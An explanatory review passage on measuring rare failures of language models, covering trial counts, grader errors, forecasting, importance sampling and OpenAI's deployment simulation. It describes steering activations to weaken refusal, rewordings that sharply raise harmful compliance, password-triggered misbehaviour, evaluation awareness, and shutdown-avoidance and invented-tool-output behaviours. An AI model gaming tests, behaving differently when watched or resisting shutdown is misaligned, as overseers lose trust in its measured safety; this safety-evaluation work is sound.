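By the same formula, a tester needs about $3/p$ trials for a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, or 30,000 if the failure occurs once in 10,000 outputs. With 10,000 trials, the chance is only 63%. Measuring that rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value requires about 100 observed failures, and therefore about a million trials. If a fix halves a failure rate of 2 in 10,000, a developer needs roughly 235,000 trials of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

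A model can easily fail a test that allows no failures, even if its failure rate is below the limit being tested. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trials with no failures. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that a process with a true failure rate of 0.5% passes this test only 22% of the time. A developer can instead decide beforehand to allow up to one failure in 473 trials, which establishes the same limit and raises the chance of passing to about 32%.

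Repeating the 299-trial test until a run has no failures is not valid, because a model that fails 1% of the time passes about one such test in twenty. If a company tests ten candidate models with this failure rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes, which is another case of the winner's curse.

### One prompt many times, or many prompts once?

The limit applies only to the distribution the tester sampled from. Ten thousand trials without a failure on one prompt put an upper limit of 0.03% on that prompt's **elicitation probability**, the chance that one fixed prompt produces a given behaviour in one trial. They provide very little evidence about other prompts.

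Results from mixed designs, which run many prompts several times each, are easy to misread. Suppose a tester runs 100 prompts 100 times each and sees no failures. If all 10,000 trials were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.03%. But if some prompts in the wider population fail every time and the rest never do, repeating a prompt adds no information, and the limit is 3%. To get a limit that holds however the failures are spread, the tester has to count each prompt only once. Treating repeated trials as independent also makes confidence intervals for ordinary scores too narrow. Zhou and colleagues found that it made their intervals for new problems about half as wide as they should have been.

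The next table shows different ways to divide a budget of 10,000 trials. It assumes that one prompt in a hundred is weak and that a weak prompt fails in one trial out of a hundred.

| Prompts | Trials per prompt | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 62% |
| 100 | 100 | 47% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1% |

Spreading a fixed number of trials over more prompts never lowers the chance of detecting a failure here, though running ten trials per prompt lowers it very little. New questions also make an average score more precise than the same number of repetitions would, as the earlier standard errors showed. *CyclicJudge* (2026) therefore recommends repetition only once the tester has used every available prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences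 between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Its planning method therefore used the budget for new questions until they ran out, and then for rewordings.

These results assume that new prompts take no effort to obtain and that only the average matters. If a prompt fails one time in a hundred, a tester who runs it once has a 99% chance of missing the failure. That may be acceptable if few people will type the prompt. But if a button in an app sends it a million times a day, it will cause 10,000 failures a day, and the tester should have run it at least 300 times. Testers also need to repeat prompts that an attacker can keep retrying. A sensible plan is to start with one trial on as many prompts as possible, then repeat the prompts that failed, that users will send most often, or whose failure would be most serious.

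Allocating outputs better can substantially reduce the number needed when the aim is to estimate an average score. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, divided 1,100 outputs per model configuration between programming tasks and repeated runs. Their confidence intervals were typically about 31% narrower than those from uniform random sampling.

### An experiment with repeated safety prompts

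In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (April 2026), Broadwater tested how repeating prompts changes the assessed safety of GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. The prompts came from AIR-BENCH, a collection of risky requests based on regulations and company policies. A shallow test ran each prompt three times at temperature zero. A deep test ran each one 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

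The April paper reports that models with similar shallow scores differed up to twofold in their failure rates in the deep test. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) is a fuller account and gives figures for two of the models. GPT-OSS and Gemma scored 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1 in the shallow test. In 9,000 trials each at temperature zero, GPT-OSS failed 7.8% of the time and Gemma 19.5%. The fuller account puts the number of prompts at 90, while the April paper puts it at about 225.

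The extra trials cannot explain this gap. A failure rate averaged over three trials per prompt is noisier than one averaged over 100, but it is not systematically lower. The shallow scoring took off half a point for a missing refusal and a full point for anything worse, so a score of 0.978 means a failure rate of at most 4.4%. If Gemma's true rate on these prompts was 19.5%, the three-trial rate would have a standard error from random sampling of at most 2.4 percentage points. Something else must have differed between the two procedures, perhaps the way they combined labels into scores. The April paper's shallow results also include failure rates of roughly 7% to 11% for three models and 31.9% for the fourth, so three trials per prompt were enough to identify the worst model.

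Repetition helped identify unstable prompts, on which a model sometimes refused and sometimes complied. If a prompt has a 5% chance of eliciting a failure on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures is 86% in three trials but less than 1% in 100. For every model, fewer prompts were free of failures in the deep test than in the shallow one.

The definition of failure had a large effect on the comparison between the two models:

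| What counts as a failure | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful content or no clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Either of these, or incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish, while most of Gemma's were answers that did not clearly refuse. GPT-4o mini graded the outputs and was instructed to fail any answer to a harmful request that lacked an explicit refusal, even if the answer was harmless. Broadwater checked 100 of the 72,620 graded outputs by hand.

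Temperature had no consistent effect on failure rates. In a preliminary experiment on Gemma, the failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. The April paper describes a similar rise in the main experiment. But in the fuller account, which compares equal numbers of trials, failure rates changed little for three models between temperatures 0 and 0.8, and GPT-OSS's fell from about 8% to 3%.

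Broadwater also reports that estimates settled after 20 to 50 trials per prompt. This may be enough for failure rates of several percent, but a prompt that fails one time in a hundred will show no failure in 50 trials about 61% of the time.

### When most flags are wrong

Grading errors matter more as failures become rarer. Suppose 1 output in 10,000 is bad, and a grader catches every bad output but also wrongly flags 1 good output in 1,000. In a million outputs, it flags the 100 bad ones and about 1,000 good ones. Only about 9% of the flags are correct, and the measured failure rate is eleven times too high. In general, the share of correct flags is

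$$\frac{rp}{rp+f(1-p)},$$

where $r$ is the share of bad outputs that the grader catches and $f$ is the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, face this problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of the content users have viewed. They adjust its instructions mainly to reduce false alarms, because at low rates these distort the estimate more than missed violations do.

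Even a grader with no known false alarms can mislead. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a test for a disorder that affects about one newborn in 250,000. The first 13,000 babies screened had all tested negative when the baby of one of the researchers tested positive, but that baby turned out to be healthy. By the rule of three, the false alarm rate after 13,000 negatives could still have been as high as 3 in 13,000, and at that rate only 1.7% of positive results would be correct.

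The simplest remedy is for people to review every flag. In the example above they would read about 1,100 outputs instead of a million. Another remedy is to correct the measured rate $m$ with the formula

$$p = \frac{m-f}{r-f}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the two error rates from a set of outputs that people have labelled. This works well for common behaviours, but for very rare ones it requires a very precise value of $f$. In the example, $m$ is 0.11% and $f$ is 0.1%, which gives the right answer of 0.01%. If the tester estimated $f$ as 0.105% instead, the answer would fall by half. To know $f$ to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to label almost 400,000 good outputs.

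Reviewing flagged outputs does not uncover the failures that the grader missed. If a grader catches only a share $r$ of failures and never raises a false alarm, the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean test rises from $3/n$ to $3/(rn)$. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language model that graded conversations with transaction agents and recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. With $r$ at 0.2, a thousand clean trials would allow a failure rate of up to 1.5% instead of 0.3%. The grader reported no failures in one batch. According to the paper, such a result sets no limit on the true rate unless people have independently checked some of the outputs.

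A tester can have people read a random sample of unflagged outputs, but the rule of three also applies to this sample, so finding no failures in 3,000 outputs only bounds the rate of missed failures among unflagged outputs at 0.1%. Measuring $r$ on a collection of known failures takes less work, but a grader may recognise these more easily than failures nobody has thought of.

### Why agents are expensive to test

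Short answers cost very little to sample. Broadwater estimates $0.95 for 50 trials on each of 225 prompts, including automatic grading, so the 30,000 trials needed to find a 1-in-10,000 failure would cost about $2.50. If an agent's task costs $5 and takes an hour, the same number of trials costs $150,000 and takes 30,000 hours, though many can run in parallel. Counting each action as a trial does not solve the problem, since a hundred sessions of 200 actions are not 20,000 independent trials. The actions in a session share a task and build on the same earlier mistakes.

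Agents can also fail in ways no tester has thought to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) puts an upper limit on the chance that the next session contains a kind of failure not yet seen. The classic estimate of this chance, the Good–Turing estimator, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions. If 40 kinds of failure have each appeared once in 1,000 sessions, the chance of a new kind in the next session is about 4%. With the new method, a developer can check the limit after every session and stop as soon as it is low enough. An ordinary 95% limit loses its guarantee under repeated checking, because each check is another chance for the limit to come out too low by luck.

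Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions of coding agents. A language model had identified failures in these sessions, and the researchers grouped them into 538 kinds. It took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. For a single kind of failure defined in advance, 29 sessions without that failure would be enough to show that its chance was below 10%. More sessions were needed to rule out new kinds because these agents failed in many different ways, most of them rare.

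They also tested a procedure in which an imperfect automatic grader labels most sessions and an audit supplies correct labels for the rest. The number of correct labels needed fell from 3,045 to 896, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943. At $5 a session, the procedure saves money only if a correct label costs more than about $14, which is plausible when a person has to read an hour of an agent's work.

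At the same price, running enough sessions to have a 95% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in a million sessions would cost about $15 million. For failures this rare, developers need methods that can estimate the rate without observing one.

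## Can failures too rare to appear in tests be forecast?

Suppose a model is given two harmful prompts 100 times each and refuses every time. A tester who only counts failures can't tell the prompts apart, but the model might comply with one of them once in 1,000 trials and with the other once in a billion. If developers can measure such small probabilities, they can find the prompts most likely to cause a failure and estimate how often failures will happen after release.

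### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set. The requests contained no jailbreak tricks. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. A small language model trained for the task graded the answers.

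| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Models that refuse almost every time could still produce these figures. A request that gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 trials on average has a 63% chance of being counted in the right-hand column.

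The number of trials can also change which model looks safer. With up to about 1,000 trials per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with more trials it gave harmful answers to more requests than Qwen did.

Grading errors could inflate the right-hand column. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even if the model never misbehaved. But Olmo-3-7B's share was only 17.9%, and it would have been higher if the grader wrongly flagged more than about one harmless answer in 50,000. A false alarm rate that low can't explain the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B. This assumes that the grader is equally accurate on all models' refusals, which may not be true.

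The experiment required more than 15 million answers. Generating that many is practical with small models and short answers, but few developers could do so with a large model for every prompt they care about.

### Extending a line to more prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, uses a small set of prompts to forecast how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce a given behavior. The method starts from each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model shows the behavior in response to that prompt. The highest elicitation probability among 100,000 prompts will usually be higher than the highest among 1,000, and the method assumes that this maximum rises in a regular way as the number of prompts grows.

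The first step is to convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

$$-\log(-\log p),$$

which increases with $p$. The researchers then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score stands for the worst of 1,000 prompts, the second highest for the worst of 500, and the tenth highest for the worst of 100. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of these numbers of prompts, so extending the line to the right gives a forecast for larger sets.

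A straight line on these axes is the same as the formula

$$-\log p_n = c\,n^{-a},$$

where $p_n$ is the forecast for the worst of $n$ prompts, and $c$ and $a$ are constants from the fit. OpenAI's formula for forecasting GPT-4's coding scores has the same form, with training compute in place of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues partly justify their choice by this resemblance, because looking through more prompts for the worst one is a kind of optimisation, as training is.

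Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. The line then gives:

| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability | $-\log p$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 |
| 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 |

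Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides $-\log p$ by 1.5. Because the forecast uses the double logarithm, it can approach 100% but never exceed it. The simpler method of assuming that the probability will keep rising a hundredfold each time would give 1% for 10,000 prompts, 100% for 100,000 and an impossible 10,000% for a million.

The worst prompt accounts for only part of the risk. If users send each of the 100,000 prompts once, the chance of at least one failure is

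$$1-\prod_{i}(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of prompt $i$. The line also gives values for the second-worst prompt, the third-worst and so on, and with these values the chance comes to about 10%. Most of that risk comes from prompts with elicitation probabilities below 1%, which would pass an ordinary test of a few trials almost every time.

### How accurate are the forecasts?

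Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance they wrote one sentence containing harmful information. They then had a version of Claude that does not refuse requests write 100,000 prompts designed to draw that information out. Each prompt's elicitation probability was the probability that a model would answer with exactly the chosen sentence. They calculated it by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens, which requires no sampling. They did this for two Claude models and for the version of each from before instruction training.

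The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A method that fits a bell curve to all the scores, rather than a line to the highest ten, was too low 72% of the time. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so the line tends to overstate the risk, which is usually the safer error in a safety test.

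However, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, then those that missed by more than a factor of ten were typically off by a factor of thousands. This may matter less than it seems, because the probability of one exact sentence is usually tiny. The thousandfold difference between one in a trillion and one in a billion would not change any decision about a release.

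An exact sentence also represents the behaviour poorly, since a model can give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each one for a key term. They used 100 trials per prompt, or 500 if fewer than ten prompts had produced a failure. For many but not all substances, the highest scores still lay roughly on a line. The forecasts were off by 17 percentage points on average, and in three quarters of cases they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's failure rate would exceed 50%.

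This version of the method can't forecast a failure that never occurs in the test. Fitting the line requires ten prompts with elicitation probabilities above zero, and a tester who estimates those probabilities by counting has to see at least one failure on each prompt. If the test produces no failures, the developer needs another way to measure very small probabilities before extending the line.

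The researchers also tried the method on prompts that don't ask for anything harmful. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company uses to adapt a model to its product, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-choice questions under each one. One answer to each question described an action such as seeking power or avoiding being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell-curve method. The error was 14 points on the questions where a developer would most need a forecast, those where no tested system prompt had led the model to prefer the bad answer.

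Forecasts can also help testers decide how to spend a testing budget. A tester can have a cheap model write many prompts or an expensive model write fewer but better ones. Forecasts from a small number of prompts of each type identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

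### Where the line can go wrong

According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the largest of many independent values tends towards one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. The method assumes that the highest scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for which the straight line is correct. Jones and colleagues found that the line often fits, but there is no proof that it must, and a test with a few hundred prompts may not produce scores extreme enough to show the pattern.

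The forecast also depends heavily on a few measurements. In the worked example, if the worst of 100 prompts had an elicitation probability of one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%. If that probability were one in 10 million, the forecast would rise to 4.9%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

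A more serious problem arises when a few prompts differ in kind from the rest. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains a phrase that makes the model comply every time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of containing no such prompt, in which case the developer could not tell from the ten highest scores that the phrase exists. The developer would still forecast 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 prompts, but there is an 86% chance that at least one of them would make the model comply every time.

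Jones and colleagues also assume that the tested prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts users will send. They suggest building the test from past usage or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that people find new uses for it. Deployment simulation, a separate method, has its own evidence on whether past prompts represent later use. Their longest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but nobody has checked this, and doing so would be extremely expensive.

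### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling is an older statistical method for measuring a small probability without waiting for the event to happen. Angell and colleagues apply it to one prompt at a time. They make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, and sample from the copy. They then correct for the alteration by giving each harmful answer a weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The estimated elicitation probability is

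$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(x_i)\,\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{altered}}(x_i)},$$

where $x_1$ to $x_k$ are the sampled answers and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the grader finds answer $x_i$ harmful and 0 if not.

Suppose there are two harmful answers that the original model might give, with a combined probability of one in 10,000. The altered copy gives each of them in 10% of trials. In 500 samples from the copy, a tester would expect:

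| Answer | Probability, original | Probability, altered | Weight | Times seen | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First harmful answer | 0.008% | 10% | 0.0008 | 50 | 0.04 |
| Second harmful answer | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 | 50 | 0.01 |
| Harmless answers | 99.99% | 80% | not needed | 400 | 0 |

The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct failure rate of one in 10,000. With 500 trials of the original model, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

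The estimate is right on average as long as the copy can produce every harmful answer that the original can, but a single estimate can still be far off. Suppose the original model also gives a third harmful answer once in 10,000 trials, and the copy gives it only once in 100,000. The true failure rate is now 2 in 10,000. In 99.5% of tests with 500 samples, the third answer won't appear, and the estimate will be around 1 in 10,000. In the remaining tests it will appear, usually once, with a weight of 10, and the estimate will jump to about 2%. These errors average out over many tests, but a developer who runs one test will almost certainly get about half the true rate.

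The altered copy therefore has to fail more often while otherwise staying close to the original. Angell and colleagues make it by activation steering, which changes a model's activations instead of only reading them, as a probe does. They take the difference between the average activations over 128 harmful prompts and over 128 harmless ones. This difference largely controls whether a model refuses. Removing part of it from the activations as the model writes produces a copy that complies more often, without further training.

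Small changes to the token probabilities can compound into very uneven weights. If the copy makes each token of an answer 5% more likely than the original does, a 200-token answer is about 17,000 times as likely under the copy. To limit this, the researchers blend the copy's token probabilities with the original's and let the original model take over after the first few tokens. The weight stops changing at that point because later tokens have the same probability in both cases. The researchers choose the strength of the steering, the blend and the switching point automatically, using a tenth of the requests.

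They report that this method matches the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that about 500 samples are enough for elicitation probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also tested two open models on questions that invite flattery or invented facts. The reduction in samples was greater for flattery, the rarer of the two behaviours.

The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures. The researchers compared their estimates with 10,000 ordinary trials per request, so a failure with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear only about once. They left out requests on which ordinary sampling found no failures. Some of their published estimates are far below one in 10,000, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, and no feasible number of ordinary trials could confirm them.

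Importance sampling also needs access to the model's internals, because the tester has to change its activations and read its token probabilities. Most outside testers of a hosted model therefore can't use it. The experiments covered single answers by models that don't write out their reasoning first. For whole conversations, the researchers give a formula that multiplies the weights of all the model's turns, with a second program playing the user. The weights would probably vary much more over an agent's long session than over one short answer.

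### The wording of a request

Because their method needed less computation to measure elicitation probabilities, Angell and colleagues could check how much these probabilities depend on wording. They had xAI's Grok-3 rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each; it refused to rewrite the other four. The rewrites kept the meaning and were not jailbreak attempts, but the elicitation probability often changed by several powers of ten. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the most harmful rewrite.

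The highest of 25 estimates of harm is likely to be high partly by chance. The researchers therefore checked 100 of the requests with ordinary sampling, at 100 trials each. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the worst rewrites. For Phi-4 the share rose from 5% to 31%, and for Qwen2.5-7B from 17% to 64%. So the differences between wordings are real, and a precise elicitation probability for one wording is weak evidence of how a model will answer the next person who asks the same thing in different words.

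A developer can deal with this by measuring many wordings and treating the results as a distribution. If a share $F$ of measured prompts have elicitation probabilities at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds it is

$$1-F^{\,n}.$$

If 1% of measured prompts exceed the threshold, for example, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the next 100 will. Angell and colleagues measured 30% of their rewrites and used this formula to forecast the results for the other 70%, with good accuracy. But they split the rewrites at random, so most of the "new" prompts were rewordings of requests they had already measured. The formula also can't forecast anything worse than the worst prompt in the test, whereas the line fitted by Jones and colleagues can. The two methods could be combined by using importance sampling to estimate elicitation probabilities for the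 ten prompts that determine the line.

### Rare prompts instead of rare answers

A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can still fail rarely if only a few prompts trigger the failure. The tester then has to search among prompts rather than answers. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simplified version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random strings of tokens to three very small models and tried to estimate how often a particular token would be the most probable next one.

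The researchers used eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code. For each kind, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities of output tokens. They then selected 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs. Ordinary sampling with that many runs would usually produce no example of the target token.

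Two of the methods use importance sampling on the prompts. They look for input tokens that raise the target's score, sample inputs in which those tokens are more common, and weight the results to correct for this. The simpler method adjusts each position separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk through possible inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together. The simpler method did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, where such combinations probably matter more.

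A third method works without finding any input that triggers the target token. It runs the model on random inputs, records the activations just before the final scores, and splits each set of activations into a part along a direction that favours the target and a part containing everything else. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 1,000 inputs give a million combinations, and counts how many would produce the target. This is valid only if the two parts are independent. Suppose each part has a one-in-1,000 chance of being extreme enough, and the target needs both. Independence implies a probability of one in a million, but if the parts always become extreme together, the true probability is one in 1,000.

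All of these methods did better than ordinary sampling, and the two that search for inputs did best. Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods that use activations, because a search can fail completely. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate if the hash is treated as random. A model that misbehaves only in response to a secret password would be similarly hard to catch by search.

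Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models, inputs and range of probabilities to test a new method that also works on activations. It reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. Suppose it starts with 1,000 sets of activations and keeps the 100 that come closest to making the target the top token. It copies these back up to 1,000, moves each copy slightly at random without letting it fall below the level already reached, and again keeps the best 100. If the target wins after six such rounds, the estimated probability is

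$$0.1^6 = 0.000001,$$

or one in a million. The random moves have to keep the activations realistic, so the method needs an assumption about how activations are distributed.

Parulekar and Liu found that the searches for inputs often turned up nothing for the rarest targets and so gave an estimate of zero. The method that recombines activations tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets. Their own method was less biased, but its errors varied more between targets. Some of its estimates were far too low, which they traced to the distribution they had assumed for the activations.

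It may seem odd that input search came out best in the first study and often returned zero in the second. The scoring probably explains much of the difference. Wu and Hilton measured the error of an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ as

$$\frac{p}{q}-\ln\frac{p}{q}-1,$$

which is infinite for an estimate of zero. They therefore adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using the true probabilities to choose the adjustment. Parulekar and Liu object that a developer would not know the true probabilities, and propose an error measure that stays finite for an estimate of zero.

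The choice of error measure also affects which activation method performs better. Wu and Hilton's formula gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low, but only 1.4 to one ten times too high. The recombination method does better on this measure because it tends to overestimate. On measures that penalize overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method was better on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly level on the two-layer model. A developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough would probably prefer the method that overestimates, but someone deciding which of many alarms to investigate might not.

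None of this is close to practical use. The inputs were random tokens rather than sentences, the largest model had four layers, and the "failure" was a single token that a developer could block. Real failures usually extend over many tokens and depend on what those tokens mean.

### How well do altered models imitate real failures?

Importance sampling works best when the altered copy fails in the same ways and proportions as the original. Such a copy would also let developers read realistic examples of a failure before any user sees one. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), most of them at the AI research organisation Transluce, tested how closely existing methods come to this ideal.

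To collect real rare outputs for comparison, the researchers had Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, answer 20 prompts from real chatbot conversations 50 million times each. This produced a billion answers of at most 50 tokens. They then used a simple text search to label every answer for seven behaviours, such as swearing, mentioning goblins or using a Chinese character. As tasks, they picked 21 combinations of a prompt and a behaviour, with the behaviour's probability ranging from about one in 100,000 to one in ten.

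For each task, a method had to build a sampler, usually an altered version of the model, that showed the behaviour in at least 10% of its answers. The researchers compared these answers with the genuine ones using the KL divergence, calculated in both directions. One direction penalises a sampler for leaving out kinds of failure that occur, and the other penalises it for including failures that the original model would hardly ever produce.

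The methods that need little computation add an instruction to the prompt or steer the activations. They soon stopped improving, no matter how much more computation the researchers used. On one swearing task, the best of many instructions written by another language model gave a divergence of about 25, meaning that a genuine answer was typically tens of billions of times less likely under the altered model than it should have been. Steering scored about 50 on the same task, the maximum for the first of the two measures, and the sample answer the researchers show was mostly gibberish.

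Fine-tuning the model on genuine failures worked better, reaching a divergence of 3 to 4 on this task, but it needed about 3.7 million runs of the model, mostly to find the failures to train on. Across all tasks, fine-tuning caught up with the methods that use little compute only after about a million runs. More complex training methods from earlier research generally did no better with the same amount of compute. Xun and colleagues conclude that no method they tested was both efficient and faithful to the original model.

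A developer who only wants to know the failure rate gains little from this kind of fine-tuning. Swearing occurs in about one in 18,000 answers in this task, and the researchers had already observed well over 100 failures by the time they had enough examples for training. Counting those failures would give the rate to within about 10%. The fine-tuned model is useful mainly for producing many more examples to study.

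The poor results for steering may differ from the savings that Angell and colleagues report because the two papers tested different things. For harmful requests, Angell and colleagues weakened a single direction that controls refusal. The samplers in PosteriorBench had to push the model towards specific content, such as goblins or swear words, which may be harder to do by adding a single vector. Xun and colleagues also found that samplers with lower divergence gave more accurate estimates of the failure rate, so divergence matters for importance sampling. In their benchmark, blending an altered model with the original for the first part of an answer reduced the divergence in both directions for every method they tried it on, which supports that part of Angell and colleagues' method.

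The same problems appeared outside the 21 tasks. On two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, the low-compute methods again produced answers very unlike the genuine ones. Xun and colleagues also tested two behaviours that only a language model could grade, encouraging a user to commit suicide and claiming to have a human body, in answers of up to 2,048 tokens. Every method did worse on these than on the main tasks, partly because differences from the original model add up over a longer text. Even a direct instruction to encourage suicide never raised that behaviour's share of answers to 10%. Yet both behaviours occurred in more than 1 in 5,000 ordinary answers, so about 450,000 such answers would have been enough to measure either rate to within about 10%, apart from grading errors.

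## Do pre-release tests predict behaviour after release?

A developer can precisely measure how often a model shows a behaviour before release and still be wrong about what users will see. The test prompts may be unlike the ones users type. The test may leave out some uses of the model, or its graders may look only for failures that somebody has already thought of. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call a model's ability or tendency to recognise a test **evaluation awareness**.

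OpenAI's figures show that test prompts can greatly overstate how often a model misbehaves after release. For its system cards, the company tests models on Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations chosen because earlier models misbehaved in them. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, failed on 21% of the harassment prompts and 6.7% of the prompts about sexual content. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports rates of 0.063% and 0.11% in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. The test rate was about 330 times the real rate for harassment and about 60 times for sexual content, so no single correction factor would convert test rates into real ones.

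OpenAI says that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic, and uses them mainly to compare models. But even the difference between two models can go in the opposite direction in real use. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the failure rate on prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 answers.

### Replaying old conversations

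In June 2026 OpenAI presented a method that needs no specially written or selected prompts. The company calls it **deployment simulation**, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a short account of it. The method has five steps:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
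2. The candidate model writes the next answer.
3. An automatic auditor searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions and count how often each behaviour occurs. They freeze these rates as forecasts.
5. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

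Suppose a user sent GPT-5.2 five messages about a tax return, and the random draw picks the third. GPT-5.4 then receives the first three messages and GPT-5.2's first two replies, and writes its own third reply. The simulation ends after that reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

Williams and colleagues applied the method to the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying information before the analysis. The researchers tracked 20 behaviours, of which 11 were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate speech, and nine were kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's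 output.

GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real answers, so a close match shows that the simulation predicted the failure rate that grader would find. If the grader misses half of the failures in both sets, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true failure rate is twice as high.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

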